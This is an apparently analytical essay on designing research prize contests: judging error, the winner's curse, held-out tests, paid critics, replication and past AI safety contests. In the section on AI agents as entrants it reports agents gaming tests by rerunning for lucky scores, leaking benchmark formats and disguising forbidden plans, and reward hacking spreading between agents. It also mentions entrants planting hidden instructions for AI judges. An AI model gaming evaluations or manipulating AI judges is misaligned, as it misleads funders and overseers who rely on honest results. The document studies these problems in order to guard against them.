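Awarding points for honest reports of failure can also reduce the temptation to report a false success. Suppose a claimed success earns 100 points, and judges catch 30% of false ones. With no penalty, a team whose project has failed expects 70 points from a false claim, so an honest report of failure would have to earn more than 70 to be the better choice. A penalty of 100 points lowers that threshold to 40, and a penalty of 200 lowers it to 10. An organiser who wants to keep penalties mild for the sake of newcomers can therefore award more points for honest reports of failure.

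If such payments are generous, some people will choose projects that are easy to fail at. The organiser can limit this by approving each question and test before the work starts, and paying the same amount whatever the result.

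## Judging: errors in choosing winners

Penalties, and payments for honesty, only work if judges can tell which entries deserve the money. Consider a contest for methods of detecting deception by AI systems. One judge might score an entry highly when another would not. All the judges might undervalue an unfamiliar method. Even if they apply the criteria perfectly, the criteria might reward accuracy on a public dataset that has little to do with deception in practice.

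An organiser can detect random disagreement by asking two judges to score the same entry. This does not reveal shared bias or bad criteria, because the judges will agree. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) gives the example of two committees that both choose papers by counting their references, so their decisions would be consistent but wrong. The paper adds that if errors are unavoidable, inconsistent ones may be preferable, because then no type of paper is rejected every time.

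### The winner's curse

The entry judged best is usually worse than its score, because errors in its favour helped it win. Suppose the true quality of 100 entries is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and one judge scores each entry with an independent error that also has a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 3.5 above average. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so the winner's true quality is only about 1.8 above average, which is also the score a new judge would give it on average.

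Averaging the scores of several independent judges reduces the error.

| Judges per entry | Winner's average score | Winner's average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| No judging error | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A second judge reduces the gap between score and quality from 1.8 to 1.0 if the judges make different mistakes. If a shared bias accounts for half the variance of each judge's error, a second judge raises the winner's quality only to 1.9, and even a thousand judges cannot raise it above 2.0.

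The effect of a wider spread in scores depends on its source. If entrants take on more varied projects, so that true quality has a standard deviation of 2, the winning entry scores about 5.6 and has a true quality of 4.5. If they instead make their entries harder to judge, so that the error has a standard deviation of 2, the funder sees the same winning score, but the winning entry's true quality is only 1.1.

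Long shots also make an apparent success less likely to be real, because so few of them succeed. Suppose that judges recognise every real success but also mistake 5% of failures for successes. If 100 entrants choose projects with a 50% chance of success, there will be about 50 real successes and 2 or 3 false ones. If they all choose projects with a 1% chance, there will be about one real success and five false ones. Requiring a second, independent judge to agree would reduce the false successes from five to about 0.25, so a funder who encourages long shots should spend more on judging.

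### Two committees for the same papers

In 2014 the machine learning conference NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the experiment, report that the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but they had only 22 in common. They agreed on about half of their acceptances, compared with the quarter or so expected if they had chosen at random. Because the sample is small, Cortes and Lawrence estimate that the true overlap could be anywhere from 38% to 62%.

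*The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment* (2023) repeated the test on a larger scale, with similar results. The committees disagreed on 23% of papers, and rerunning the process would have changed about half of the accepted list. The analysis suggests that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary decisions. A contest that awards one prize among 100 entries is far more selective than a conference that accepts a quarter of its submissions. In the example with one judge, the best entry wins about one time in four.

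Cortes and Lawrence also split the variance of the 2014 scores into three parts: 1.28 from opinion shared by a paper's reviewers, 0.24 from some reviewers being stricter than others, and 1.27 from reviewers' individual opinions of the paper. Correcting for strictness removes less than a tenth of the variance. The rest is split almost equally between shared and individual opinion, as in the winner's curse example. But shared opinion includes any bias that all reviewers have in common, so true quality may account for less than half of the remaining variance.

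Seven years later, reviewers' scores had almost no correlation with citations among accepted papers (0.05), and a correlation of 0.22 among the rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence could trace. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Citations are an imperfect measure of value, and correlations tend to be weaker among papers with similar scores. Still, the results suggest that reviewers are better at recognising weak papers than at ranking strong ones.

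Discussion may not help judges choose better winners. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) cites a study of grant panels in which discussion made members of the same panel agree more but different panels agree less. A panel may therefore be unanimous because its members adopted one judge's mistake. Organisers can keep more of the benefit of independent judging by collecting scores before the judges meet.

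### Novel methods and surprising results

The best experiment on how judges treat novelty is reported in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016). The team worked with a US medical school on a contest that offered $2,500 for each of the 12 best research proposals on endocrine disease. They randomly assigned 150 proposals to 142 medical researchers, who each scored about 15 of them from 1 to 10. Entrants and judges did not know one another's identities, and the judges worked alone.

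A librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical keywords. Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty by the share of keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. After controlling for topic, the author's record and features of the text, they estimated that the most novel proposals scored 2.7 points lower than the least novel. The most novel fifth accounted for most of this difference. At low levels of novelty, a small increase in novelty raised the score.

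The researchers could not observe the proposals' true quality, so very novel proposals may really have been worse on average. They think it more likely that judges misunderstand unfamiliar ideas. Adding judges would not correct this mistake if they all made it.

Other evidence is mostly consistent with this. In *Peer review*, Gallo and Schmaling (2022) asked reviewers to score mock assessments of proposals and found that the risks described in the assessments predicted the scores better than the strengths did. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* examines more than 100,000 renewal cycles of grants from the US National Institutes of Health. Wang summarises the evidence as showing an apparent penalty for investigators who change direction.

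Judges can be wary of novel methods and still be attracted to impressive claims. For example, an entry that reports catching 99% of a model's lies with a familiar method would appeal to them because they already understand the method and the figure is high.

The evidence for this attraction is less direct. Gross and Bergstrom (2021), in *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research*, argue that reviewing finished work encourages risky projects, while reviewing proposals discourages them. Suppose a researcher gives an idea a 50% chance of working and everyone else gives it 5%. A panel reviewing the proposal will use its own estimate of 5%. If the researcher does the work anyway and it succeeds, others will value the result because it changes their minds. This is a good reason to award prizes for results instead of plans. But if judges favour results that change their minds, they will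 also favour false results that do this, and these are harder to avoid when real successes are rare.

Reviewers also miss errors they could easily check. According to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*, the company GPTZero analysed 4,841 papers accepted for NeurIPS 2025 and found at least 100 invented citations in 51 of them. At least three reviewers had read each paper. The reviewers evidently had not looked up those references, though the invented citations do not show that the papers' results were wrong.

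### One prize, several prizes or none

Splitting the prize money among several awards reduces how much a team can lose from a small judging error. Suppose that two leading entries differ in true quality by 0.2 and that one judge scores each with an error of standard deviation 1. The judge will rank the worse entry higher 44% of the time. With a single prize of $80,000, this mistake costs the better team the full $80,000. With prizes of $50,000 and $30,000 it costs $20,000, and with two prizes of $40,000 it costs nothing.

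In the example with 100 entries and one judge, the ten highest scorers include the truly best entry about three-quarters of the time. The ten have an average quality of 1.2, compared with 1.8 for the top scorer, but the best entry among them has an average quality of about 2.4. Ten awards therefore suit a funder who can find out later which entry was best, perhaps by paying for further tests.

The standard for a threshold prize must allow for judging error. With one judge, an entry's expected quality is half its score, so a funder who wants an expected quality of at least 2 must require a score of 4. At least one of the 100 entries will reach that score about 21% of the time. With two judges, an average score of 3 is enough, and at least one entry will reach it about 51% of the time. Better judging therefore makes a strict standard less discouraging for entrants.

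An organiser might also want to rescue an entry that only one judge likes. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has done this since 2017 with a "golden ticket", which lets one reviewer fund a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Wang tested the idea on 10,625 papers that the machine learning conference ICLR had rejected, comparing ways of choosing a few more to accept. The papers with the highest average scores had a mean citation percentile 7.75 points higher than those with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer, which did about as well as papers chosen by lottery.

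This is fairly good evidence for giving extra prizes to the entries with the next-highest average scores. It is weaker evidence against golden tickets, because Wang inferred reviewers' enthusiasm from gaps between scores, and a reviewer with only one ticket might use it more carefully. Citations may also not reflect the value of an unusual idea.

Choosing entries that divide the judges has similar problems. *Choose Your Moments* finds that biomedical researchers prefer to fund projects on which reviewers disagree. Yet Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers disagreed no more about novel proposals than about others, so choosing divisive entries may not help novel ones. In Wang's data, this method had no clear advantage over a lottery.

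### Easier contests and abler winners

Some funders care more about finding able researchers to hire or support than about the entries. Fang and Noe (2018) argue in *Less competition, more meritocracy?* that a smaller or easier contest can be better for finding them because weak entrants then gamble less.

In their model, each entrant is either strong or weak and knows which. Strong entrants perform better on average, but any entrant can take gambles that leave their own average unchanged, as in the earlier models of risk-taking. Suppose a strong entrant averages 2 and a weak one averages 1. The weak entrant can copy the strong entrant's strategy half the time and score 0 otherwise, and so win at least half as often as the strong one. Or the weak entrant can compete only with other weak entrants for the places the strong ones leave.

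When places are scarce, few are left over, so the weak entrants challenge the strong ones. Each strong entrant is then exactly twice as likely to win as each weak one. If a fraction θ of entrants are strong and they perform r times as well on average, the probability that a winner is strong is

θr/(θr + 1 − θ).

With θ = 1/2 and r = 2, a contest with one place chooses a strong entrant two-thirds of the time. The formula does not include the number of entrants, so the result is the same with two entrants or a thousand, because the additional competition leads weak entrants to gamble more. If the additional entrants are less likely to be strong than the original ones, admitting them makes the selection worse.

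The number of places matters too. Fang and Noe give an example with eight entrants, each equally likely to be strong or weak. The last column below is the number of strong entrants selected plus the number of weak entrants rejected.

| Places | Strong entrants selected if all strong entrants outrank all weak ones | Strong entrants selected when entrants can gamble | Correct decisions out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
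| 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 3.45 | 2.67 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 3.82 | 3.33 | 5.7 |
| 6 | 3.96 | 3.96 | 5.9 |
| 7 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 5.0 |

With five places, a weak entrant wins 42% of the time by challenging strong ones, but would win only 30% of the time if all weak entrants settled for the leftover places. With six places, a weak entrant wins 51% of the time by settling and 50% by challenging, so weak entrants stop challenging. The organiser does best with six places, even though only four entrants are likely to be strong and the sixth place will probably go to a weak one.

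An organiser with only one place to offer can also reduce gambling by approving several entrants and picking the winner from them at random. In this example, approving five entrants and picking one at random selects a strong entrant two-thirds of the time, as often as choosing the highest scorer does, and entrants take smaller risks. Fang and Noe's results also hold when entrants can raise their average performance through effort.

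A funder who wants the best result should be more cautious about running an easier contest, because bold gambles can raise the quality of the best entry. But the gambles may also be overclaims. In an earlier version of the paper, *Lowering the bar and limiting the field* (2018), Fang and Noe mention researchers who falsify data or exaggerate its significance when they compete for grants. A funder who cannot detect such behavior has another reason to make the contest easier.

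### AI models as judges

GPTZero's analysis of citations and *To Err Is Human* both show that AI can find errors that human judges overlook. In each case the software pointed to particular errors, which a person could then check. Success at finding errors does not show that a model is good at ranking entries by importance.

One model may make the same mistake every time it reads an entry, so ten readings by it aren't equivalent to ten independent judges. A panel of different models may also share mistakes, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models often give the same wrong answer.

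Entrants can also practise on an AI judge. If rewording an entry changes the model's score with a standard deviation of 1 point, an entrant who writes 100 versions and submits the highest-scoring one gains 2.5 points on average without improving the research. Entrants might also hide instructions to the model in the text. Keeping the model and its prompt secret would make these tactics harder, although a popular model is easy to guess. It is safer to have AI list possible errors before human judges decide, and to show entrants the list so that they can answer false accusations.

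### Choosing rules for the panel

**Published criteria** show entrants what counts and can reduce disagreement between judges who would otherwise weigh originality and rigour differently. Cortes and Lawrence suggest separate scores for clarity, rigour, significance and originality, which the organisers combine by an agreed formula. Entrants can write a polished paragraph for each criterion, regardless of the quality of their research. Judges can also game the formula by lowering the rigour score of an entry they find dull.

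**Averaging separate scores for soundness and importance** can let a flawed entry win. An entry that scores 2 for soundness and 10 for importance averages 6, and beats one that scores 7 and 4, which averages 5.5. The organiser can prevent this by setting a minimum soundness score and ranking the entries that meet it by importance. A minimum of 6 would exclude the first entry and keep the second.

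The organiser then has to decide how many objections should exclude an entry. Suppose that each of three judges independently notices a fatal flaw 70% of the time, and wrongly objects to a sound entry 10% of the time. If one objection is enough, 3% of flawed entries pass, but the panel excludes 27% of sound ones. If two are required, the panel excludes 3% of sound entries, but 22% of flawed ones pass. Excluding entries after one objection suits a contest for safety tests that developers will rely on, while requiring two suits a contest for new ideas. Requiring judges to name the flaw and letting the entrant reply could reduce both kinds of error, and some claims can be tested instead of left to the judges' opinion.

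Checking every entry thoroughly may take too long. If each check takes eight hours, checking 100 entries takes 800 hours. The organiser could instead rank the entries by importance and check them from the top until one passes. If one in six of the top-ranked entries is sound, this takes about 48 hours on average. Entrants can game a soundness requirement by claiming so little that nothing could be wrong, so the organiser should also set a minimum for importance and withhold the prize if no entry is both sound and important enough.

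**Blind review** prevents judges from favouring famous names, but it does not remove bias against unfamiliar ideas. Boudreau and colleagues found that judges scored novel proposals lower even though they did not know who had written them. In a small field, judges may also recognise an author from the topic or earlier posts, and an entrant can make this easier by citing their own work prominently.

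**Judges from outside the field** are less likely to share its assumptions, but they also notice fewer problems. In the medical contest, researchers who had never published on endocrine disease gave scores 0.4 points higher on average than those who had. Boudreau and colleagues attribute the specialists' lower scores to seeing more flaws, and suggest that specialists are more discerning, especially among the best proposals. Entrants can exploit an outside panel with confident writing and impressive demonstrations. An organiser could ask specialists to judge soundness and outsiders to help judge importance. If the specialists' scores count towards the ranking, each entry should have a similar mix of judges, because an entry with more specialists would otherwise be at a disadvantage.

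Organisers should also be careful about rewarding judges for agreeing with one another. *Incentives, Quality, and Risks* (2013) examines a US National Science Foundation pilot scheme in which applicants reviewed one another's proposals and could earn a bonus for the quality of their reviews. It warns that the bonus discouraged reviewers from supporting a risky proposal if they expected the others to disagree. Organisers could instead pay judges for each error they find, provided the entrant or another specialist confirms it.

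## Verification: paying after a claim has been tested

Judges assess an entry from what the entrant submitted, while testers gather new evidence that could show its claim to be false. Suppose an entry reports that a monitor catches 90% of a model's lies. Three judges might read the report carefully and find nothing wrong, but a tester who runs the monitor on lies its designers have never seen might find that it catches only 60%.

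An organiser can get such evidence from held-out tests, paid critics or replication, or can delay payment until other people have used the work.

### Held-out tests

A held-out test catches methods that work only on the cases their designers tuned them to. Chen, Wen and Kirchner used several kinds of held-out test in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a 2026 study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. They asked AI agents to train small language models out of ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and sycophancy. For each misbehaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes and received scores on three to five benchmarks. The agents knew which benchmarks they were optimising for but never saw the test questions.

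Chen and colleagues then scored the methods on a benchmark that they had never mentioned to the agents. For all ten kinds of misbehaviour, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model. They also ran behavioural audits, in which one AI model invents situations that might tempt the trained model to misbehave and a judge model scores the worst response. The trained models did better than the untrained ones in almost every comparison. The gains also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

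Chen and colleagues also used the held-out benchmark to help decide which of the leading methods to audit. Luck on that benchmark could have influenced their choice, so they treated the audit results, which had not affected the choice, as the real test. If a contest shows entrants their held-out scores after every round, those scores stop being an independent test in the same way, because entrants will keep whatever happens to score well.

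The study also compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year. These researchers had up to eight hours each and proposed 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten kinds of misbehaviour. The agents' best method scored higher on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the best human idea. At about $4 an hour for each of five agents, those hours cost roughly $130 in model use, excluding the computers used for training. A researcher paid $150 an hour costs $1,200 for eight hours.

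This comparison favours the agents. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. The scores also came from the benchmarks the agents had spent those hours optimising for. A contest between people and agents would be fairer if both could revise equally often and only the held-out results counted.

A held-out test can miss harm if it has too few questions. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. But they tested each with only 200 or 300 questions, so the check could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell under all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, yet all ten passed. An organiser who announces that an entry passed a test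 should therefore also state the smallest fault the test could reliably detect.

A test may also leave out conditions that matter in practice. In an earlier experiment, nine copies of Claude looked for ways that a weaker model could help train a stronger one. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes trying the two best methods on held-out datasets. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the effect vanished when the company applied the winning method to its production models. The later study had more success with a large model. Training data written by an agent brought an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released version.

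Most of the effort in a held-out test goes into building it, since the organiser has to find or write material that entrants haven't seen and check that it measures the right thing. The organiser can hold out models as well as questions, as the Inverse Scaling Prize did in its search for tasks on which larger models do worse.

### When the entrant is an AI agent

These tests are more necessary with AI agents, which sometimes satisfy a test without doing the task. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a report on the same results, lists the highest rates as 50.9% for Grok 4.7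 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Even the lowest of these rates matters in a contest, because entrants submit their best-scoring attempt. If an agent has a 0.8% chance of cheating on each of 100 independent attempts, there is a 55% chance that it cheats at least once. At a rate of 8%, it is almost certain to cheat at least once. If cheating produces the highest score, the entrant will probably submit that attempt, perhaps without knowing how the agent got the score.

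Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of their agents' 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent reran the same method in the hope of a luckier score. Only one cheat, a rerun, reached the top three on a leaderboard. A held-out test deals with reruns fairly well because the luck is unlikely to repeat. In other cases, agents copied a benchmark's format into their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. The researchers caught these by having another model read records of the agents' reasoning and actions. A contest open to agents could require entrants to submit such records. The records won't reveal all cheating. UK AISI warns that its own monitor may miss some, and it treats its measured rates as lower bounds.

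An agent may also look up an answer that the test's designers expected it to work out. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this "solution contamination". Organisers can prevent much of it by keeping the held-out material offline and running the entries themselves.

Cheating can also spread between agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had teammates' work to copy. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Rejecting the cheat helped only partly, as 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer rejected it. An organiser who publishes disqualified entries during a contest could therefore teach other agents the cheat. Publishing code halfway through, as the ARC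 Prize encouraged with its milestone prizes, carries the same risk if the code contains an unnoticed cheat.

### Paying people to break an entry

Critics who are paid for breaking an entry will look for cases that the author of a held-out test didn't think of. In a builder and breaker contest, builders propose methods, breakers try to show that the methods fail, and judges settle disputes. The ELK contest, about getting AI systems to report what they know, relied on counterexamples in a similar way.

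*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown et al., 2018) describes a contest of this kind for image classifiers. Defenders would build a program that labels a picture as a bird or a bicycle, or declines to answer. Attackers would look for a picture that is unmistakably one or the other but that the program confidently mislabels. Every few weeks, the organisers would select promising defences and offer a small prize to the first team to break them. The first defence to survive for 90 days without a single confident error would win a large prize.

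The contest seems never to have got beyond a warm-up against known attacks, and there is no public record of anyone winning the large prize. It is hard to learn much from this, since the prize might have gone unclaimed because no defence was good enough or because too few people tried.

A rule that requires a model to survive every attack also becomes stricter as more people attack. In a public competition that Gray Swan held in November 2026, attackers broke the most resistant of 24 models in 0.3% of attempts. If attempts were independent, that model would have a 5% chance of surviving 1,000 of them. An organiser could fix the number of attempts as well as the number of days, or pay according to the failure rate.

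Critics are cheap to hire when they can make attempts quickly and a success is easy to recognise. Gray Swan (2025) reports that a month-long challenge with the UK's AI Security Institute paid $171,800 in prizes and produced 62,000 successful attacks on 22 models, or less than $3 per success. Finding a flaw in a long theoretical argument costs far more. Suppose a specialist would need a week, worth $3,000, to check an entry and would find a fatal flaw half the time if there were one. If the entry has a 20% chance of containing such a flaw, the bounty must exceed $30,000 to make the search worthwhile. If the chance is 5%, it must exceed $120,000.

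The most credible entries will therefore attract the fewest critics, and an entry that nobody examined will look the same as one that survived a thorough search. The organiser can avoid this by paying specialists to look for flaws, whether or not they find any. If three specialists independently examine the first entry for $3,000 each and find nothing, the chance that it is sound rises from 80% to 97%.

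The ERROR project, which researchers at the University of Bern started in 2024, pays reviewers a fee to examine an influential published paper and a bonus that depends on how serious the errors they find are. It also pays authors who cooperate, because reviewers often need their data and code. Authors can refuse to take part, so the project may miss the least careful ones. A contest can make cooperation a condition of entry.

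A bounty without a fee may take a long time to attract anyone. FQxI's *I Paid the Clanker* tells how the physicist Garrett Lisi offered $100 in 2007 for sign errors in his online notes, and an AI agent claimed it in September 2026. Automated searches are quicker, but someone has to confirm what they find. *ACX Grants Results 2025* describes a $50,000 grant for software that looks for fabricated data. The software had found irregularities in 5 of 92 published papers, leading to two corrections and one likely retraction. The grant pays for scanning another 20,000 papers at $2.50 each. At the same rate, the software would flag nearly 1,100 of them, and checking each one properly could take a person days.

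### Replication before payment

A replicator repeats the work to check whether they get the same main result. Rerunning the entrant's code can expose invented numbers and lucky runs, but it also repeats any bug in the code. Rebuilding the method from its written description can expose those bugs, though it may take as long as the original project. If the benchmark measures the wrong thing, both kinds of replication will reproduce the misleading result.

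An entry is easier to replicate when its description is complete. In the study by Chen and colleagues, each agent had to write a short paper about its method before seeing any results. A monitor rejected the method if the paper didn't match the code or left out a detail needed to reproduce it. Contest organisers could ask entrants for the same kind of paper, and could save money by replicating only the entries in line for a prize.

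Replications can also give wrong results. Suppose that half of the prospective winners' claims are true, and that a replication succeeds for 80% of true claims and 10% of false ones. A claim that passes is then 89% likely to be true, but a fifth of the entrants with true claims lose their prize. If every entrant who fails gets a second replication, only 4% of those with true claims lose their prize, but the chance that a passing claim is true falls to 83%. The second attempt seems worth the money when a failed replication would cost a researcher months of income.

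### Prizes for work already done

Some of a result's faults and much of its value become visible only when other people build on it. Harms pays his retroactive prizes out of the Corrigibility Research Fund, which he manages alone. In *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026), he promised more than $100,000 in prizes for the year and a similar amount in grants. Researchers did not have to apply for the prizes. After rounds of $27,000 in July and $48,000 in September, he hoped to give out more than $60,000 in December.

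These prizes are retroactive but do not depend on a test. Harms rewarded mostly recent work and called the awards "more ad-hoc than I'd like". He passed over several of the field's best-known researchers to help less established people, and he excluded anyone at his own employer, whatever the merit of their work. These are reasonable choices for a small fund, but they make it hard for researchers to predict whether good work will be rewarded. Waiting longer would not settle whether a claim is true unless somebody tested or used the work in the meantime.

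Paying later also means researchers must support themselves while they work. The two rounds paid about two dozen winners an average of about $3,100 each. One winner, Rubi Hudson, received $14,000, but a researcher with a one in five chance of an award that size can expect only $2,800 on average, which will not cover months of work. The fund therefore also offers grants, typically of $5,000 to $35,000, which can get a project started before any prize. Grants shift the risk to the fund, and Harms, in *Corrigibility Research Fund grantees round 1*, sees a good chance that many of the recipients won't deliver much of importance, though he regards helping newcomers as part of the fund's purpose.

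An investor could take the risk instead by paying a researcher now in return for any later prize. If the investor paid $2,000 for a one in five chance of $14,000, the researcher would have some income immediately and the investor would gain $800 on average. Harms says he would especially like to encourage such partnerships. But he also says the fund's long-term existence is not guaranteed, which makes its future prizes a poor investment.

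The strongest reason to accept these problems is Gross and Bergstrom's argument that paying for finished work encourages long shots. We can calculate the size of the effect if a result's value is how far it moves other researchers' beliefs. Suppose that most researchers give an idea a 5% chance of being right, one gives it 60%, and an experiment would settle the question. Showing that the idea is right would move general opinion by 95 percentage points, and showing that it is wrong would move it by 5. A panel that shares the general opinion expects a change of 9.5 points (0.05 × 95 + 0.95 × 5), while the researcher expects 59. On a conventional question where everyone gives the answer a 50% chance, both expect a change of 50. The panel would therefore fund the conventional question, but a researcher who expects payment afterwards would choose the unusual one.

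Testing claims before paying for them removes much of the reward for surprising claims that are false and keeps the reward for those that are true. Requiring researchers to win a grant or find an investor first would weaken this effect, since they would again have to choose projects that look promising to someone else.

### Splitting the payment

An organiser could pay $20,000 of a $50,000 prize at the deadline and the other $30,000 six months later if a replication succeeds. Suppose an entrant expects to win with a draft that has a 40% chance of containing a fatal error the judges would not notice. Each week of checking halves that chance and takes time worth $1,500 to the entrant. As before, replications succeed for 80% of true claims and 10% of false ones.

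The first week of checking lowers the chance of error from 40% to 20%. This raises the chance of a successful replication by 14 percentage points, which is worth $4,200 to the entrant. A second week is worth $2,100 and a third only $1,050, so the entrant checks for two weeks.

| Share paid after replication | Weeks of checking | Remaining chance of error | Paid at the deadline | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
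| None | 0 | 40% | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 60% | 2 | 10% | $20,000 | $41,900 |
| All | 3 | 5% | $0 | $38,250 |

Splitting the payment produces most of the extra care that delaying all of it would, and still gives the winner $20,000 straight away. It also saves the funder $8,100 on average, which can go towards the replication.

The delayed part of the prize is worth less to the entrant than its face value. Someone who borrows at 20% a year would value $30,000 paid in six months at about $27,400 today, even if they were sure of receiving it. If they also thought there was a 15% chance that the fund would close first, they would value it at about $23,300. The funder can remove the discount for the risk of closure by placing the money with an independent organisation before the contest opens.

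The organiser should also decide in advance what happens to the money if the replication fails. If it went to the runner-up, the runner-up would have a reason to hope for failure, and perhaps to withhold help from the replicators. Keeping it for the next contest would be safer. A conceptual argument can't be replicated, so the second payment could depend on whether paid critics find a fatal flaw.

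## Safety research contests held since 2017: rules and results

Entrants in the 2022 Inverse Scaling Prize looked for tasks that language models do worse at as they get larger, and the organizers tested their claims before awarding prizes. Models usually improve with size, so an exception might reveal a fault in how developers train them. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) lists up to ten third prizes of $5,000, five second prizes of $20,000 and a grand prize of $100,000. The organizers received 99 submissions over two rounds and awarded eleven third prizes and nothing higher, paying $55,000 of a possible $250,000.

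Each team submitted at least 300 questions with answers, a plot showing how GPT-3 models of different sizes performed on them, and an argument that the failure mattered. In one winning task, models had to complete the sentence "A beagle is not a type of..." with "dog" or "pigeon". Small models chose at random, while many larger ones chose "dog" more often, apparently because they had learned what a beagle is but failed to account for the word "not".

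### Six criteria for a $100,000 prize

Reviewers judged each entry on six criteria, with a higher standard for the grand prize than for an accepted task.

| Criterion | Accepted task | Grand prize |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Performance falls fairly steadily with size | Performance falls at every step |
| Generality | Some public and some private models show the trend | Every model tested shows it |
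| Importance | A fairly convincing case that the failure would harm someone or shows where models fail | A very convincing case that developers must change how they build or release models |
| Novelty | New and somewhat surprising | New, surprising and informative about language models |
| Coverage | Several versions and wordings of the task | Almost all the important ones |
| Reproducibility | A weaker trend when organisers rebuild the task from its description | A trend at least as strong |

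The reproducibility criterion guards against a common form of exaggeration. A team could try thousands of questions, keep only those that large models happened to get wrong, and present them as typical. Rebuilding the task from its description would expose this selection.

The organisers also tested the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, which entrants could not use while preparing their datasets. First-round entrants then received these results and could submit improved versions. This probably raised the quality of the entries, but it made the private models a less independent test in the second round. Two first-round winners had updated datasets accepted.

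A team could also have produced a false trend by marking correct answers as wrong, since better models would then score worse. To prevent this, workers from the data-labelling company Surge AI answered a random sample of at least 50 questions from each winning task. Their answers matched the teams' 98% to 100% of the time. Even perfect agreement on 50 questions can't rule out an error rate of up to about 6%.

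The workers' check missed a flaw in Modus Tollens, a winning task in which models had to judge whether a conclusion followed from two statements. The right answer to every question was "Yes", so a model that always said "Yes" would score 100% and one that always said "No" would score 0%, regardless of their ability to reason logically. The workers agreed with 98.8% of the answers because the individual answers were right. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their paper. An organiser could have caught it by working out the score for giving the same answer every time.

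Partway through the second round, the organisers also tried to reduce duplication by publishing a list of possible causes of inverse scaling that no submission had yet used. The eleven winners still fell into four groups by suspected cause. Four winning tasks exploited a model's tendency to repeat familiar text instead of following instructions, and four contained an easier task that a model could perform instead of the intended one.

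### Trends that reversed in larger models

The contest tested models from 2022 and earlier. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested the winning tasks on Google's PaLM, whose largest version was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. Performance on six tasks fell at first and then rose again in the largest models. Performance on one task improved steadily, and on only four did it still fall as models grew. When the researchers added one worked example to each question, those four trends also levelled off or reversed.

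The beagle question suggests why. A small model can't do the task at all, a medium-sized one identifies a beagle as a dog but doesn't account for "not", and a large enough one handles both. Wei and colleagues did not test this hypothesis directly, and PaLM's largest version still did no better than its smallest on several of the tasks. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was nearly perfect on Modus Tollens but did worse than random guessing on a task that required an unexpected ending to a famous phrase.

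Tasks with the same suspected cause did not always have the same results on PaLM. Two of the four tasks that exploited familiar text reversed, as did two of the four with a misleading easier task.

Withholding the top prizes therefore looks wise in hindsight, though this seems partly due to luck. Modus Tollens showed strong inverse scaling on every model the organisers evaluated for the contest, so it could have met the grand prize's standard for generality. If it had won, the organisers would have paid $100,000 for a trend that the next generation of models reversed. They withheld the prize because of the importance criterion. McKenzie and colleagues say that many entries did not sufficiently demonstrate serious real-world consequences. Because that criterion concerned harm, it would not have protected the funder from an entry with a frightening application and an equally temporary trend.

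The next larger model is the best held-out test of a claim about what happens as models grow. An organiser could pay part of the grand prize at the deadline and the rest once tests on that model confirm the trend. The entrant might have to wait a year, and would depend on a company being willing to run the test.

The unpaid prizes may mean that no task of the kind the organisers wanted existed in 2022, or that nobody looked hard enough. The prize schedule gave people a reason to look, because a team certain of a third prize would gain on average by giving it up for any attempt with more than a 5% chance of the grand prize. But the published account concentrates on the winners, so it does not show how many losing entries were failed long shots and how many were weak versions of safe ideas.

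### Paying for proposals that need a new counterexample

In the ELK contest, also in 2022, ARC paid for ideas that nobody had tested on a model. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", or getting an AI system to report what it knows. ARC's example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what a security camera will show. A second component, the reporter, answers people's questions about the vault. People train the reporter on cases where they can tell what happened.

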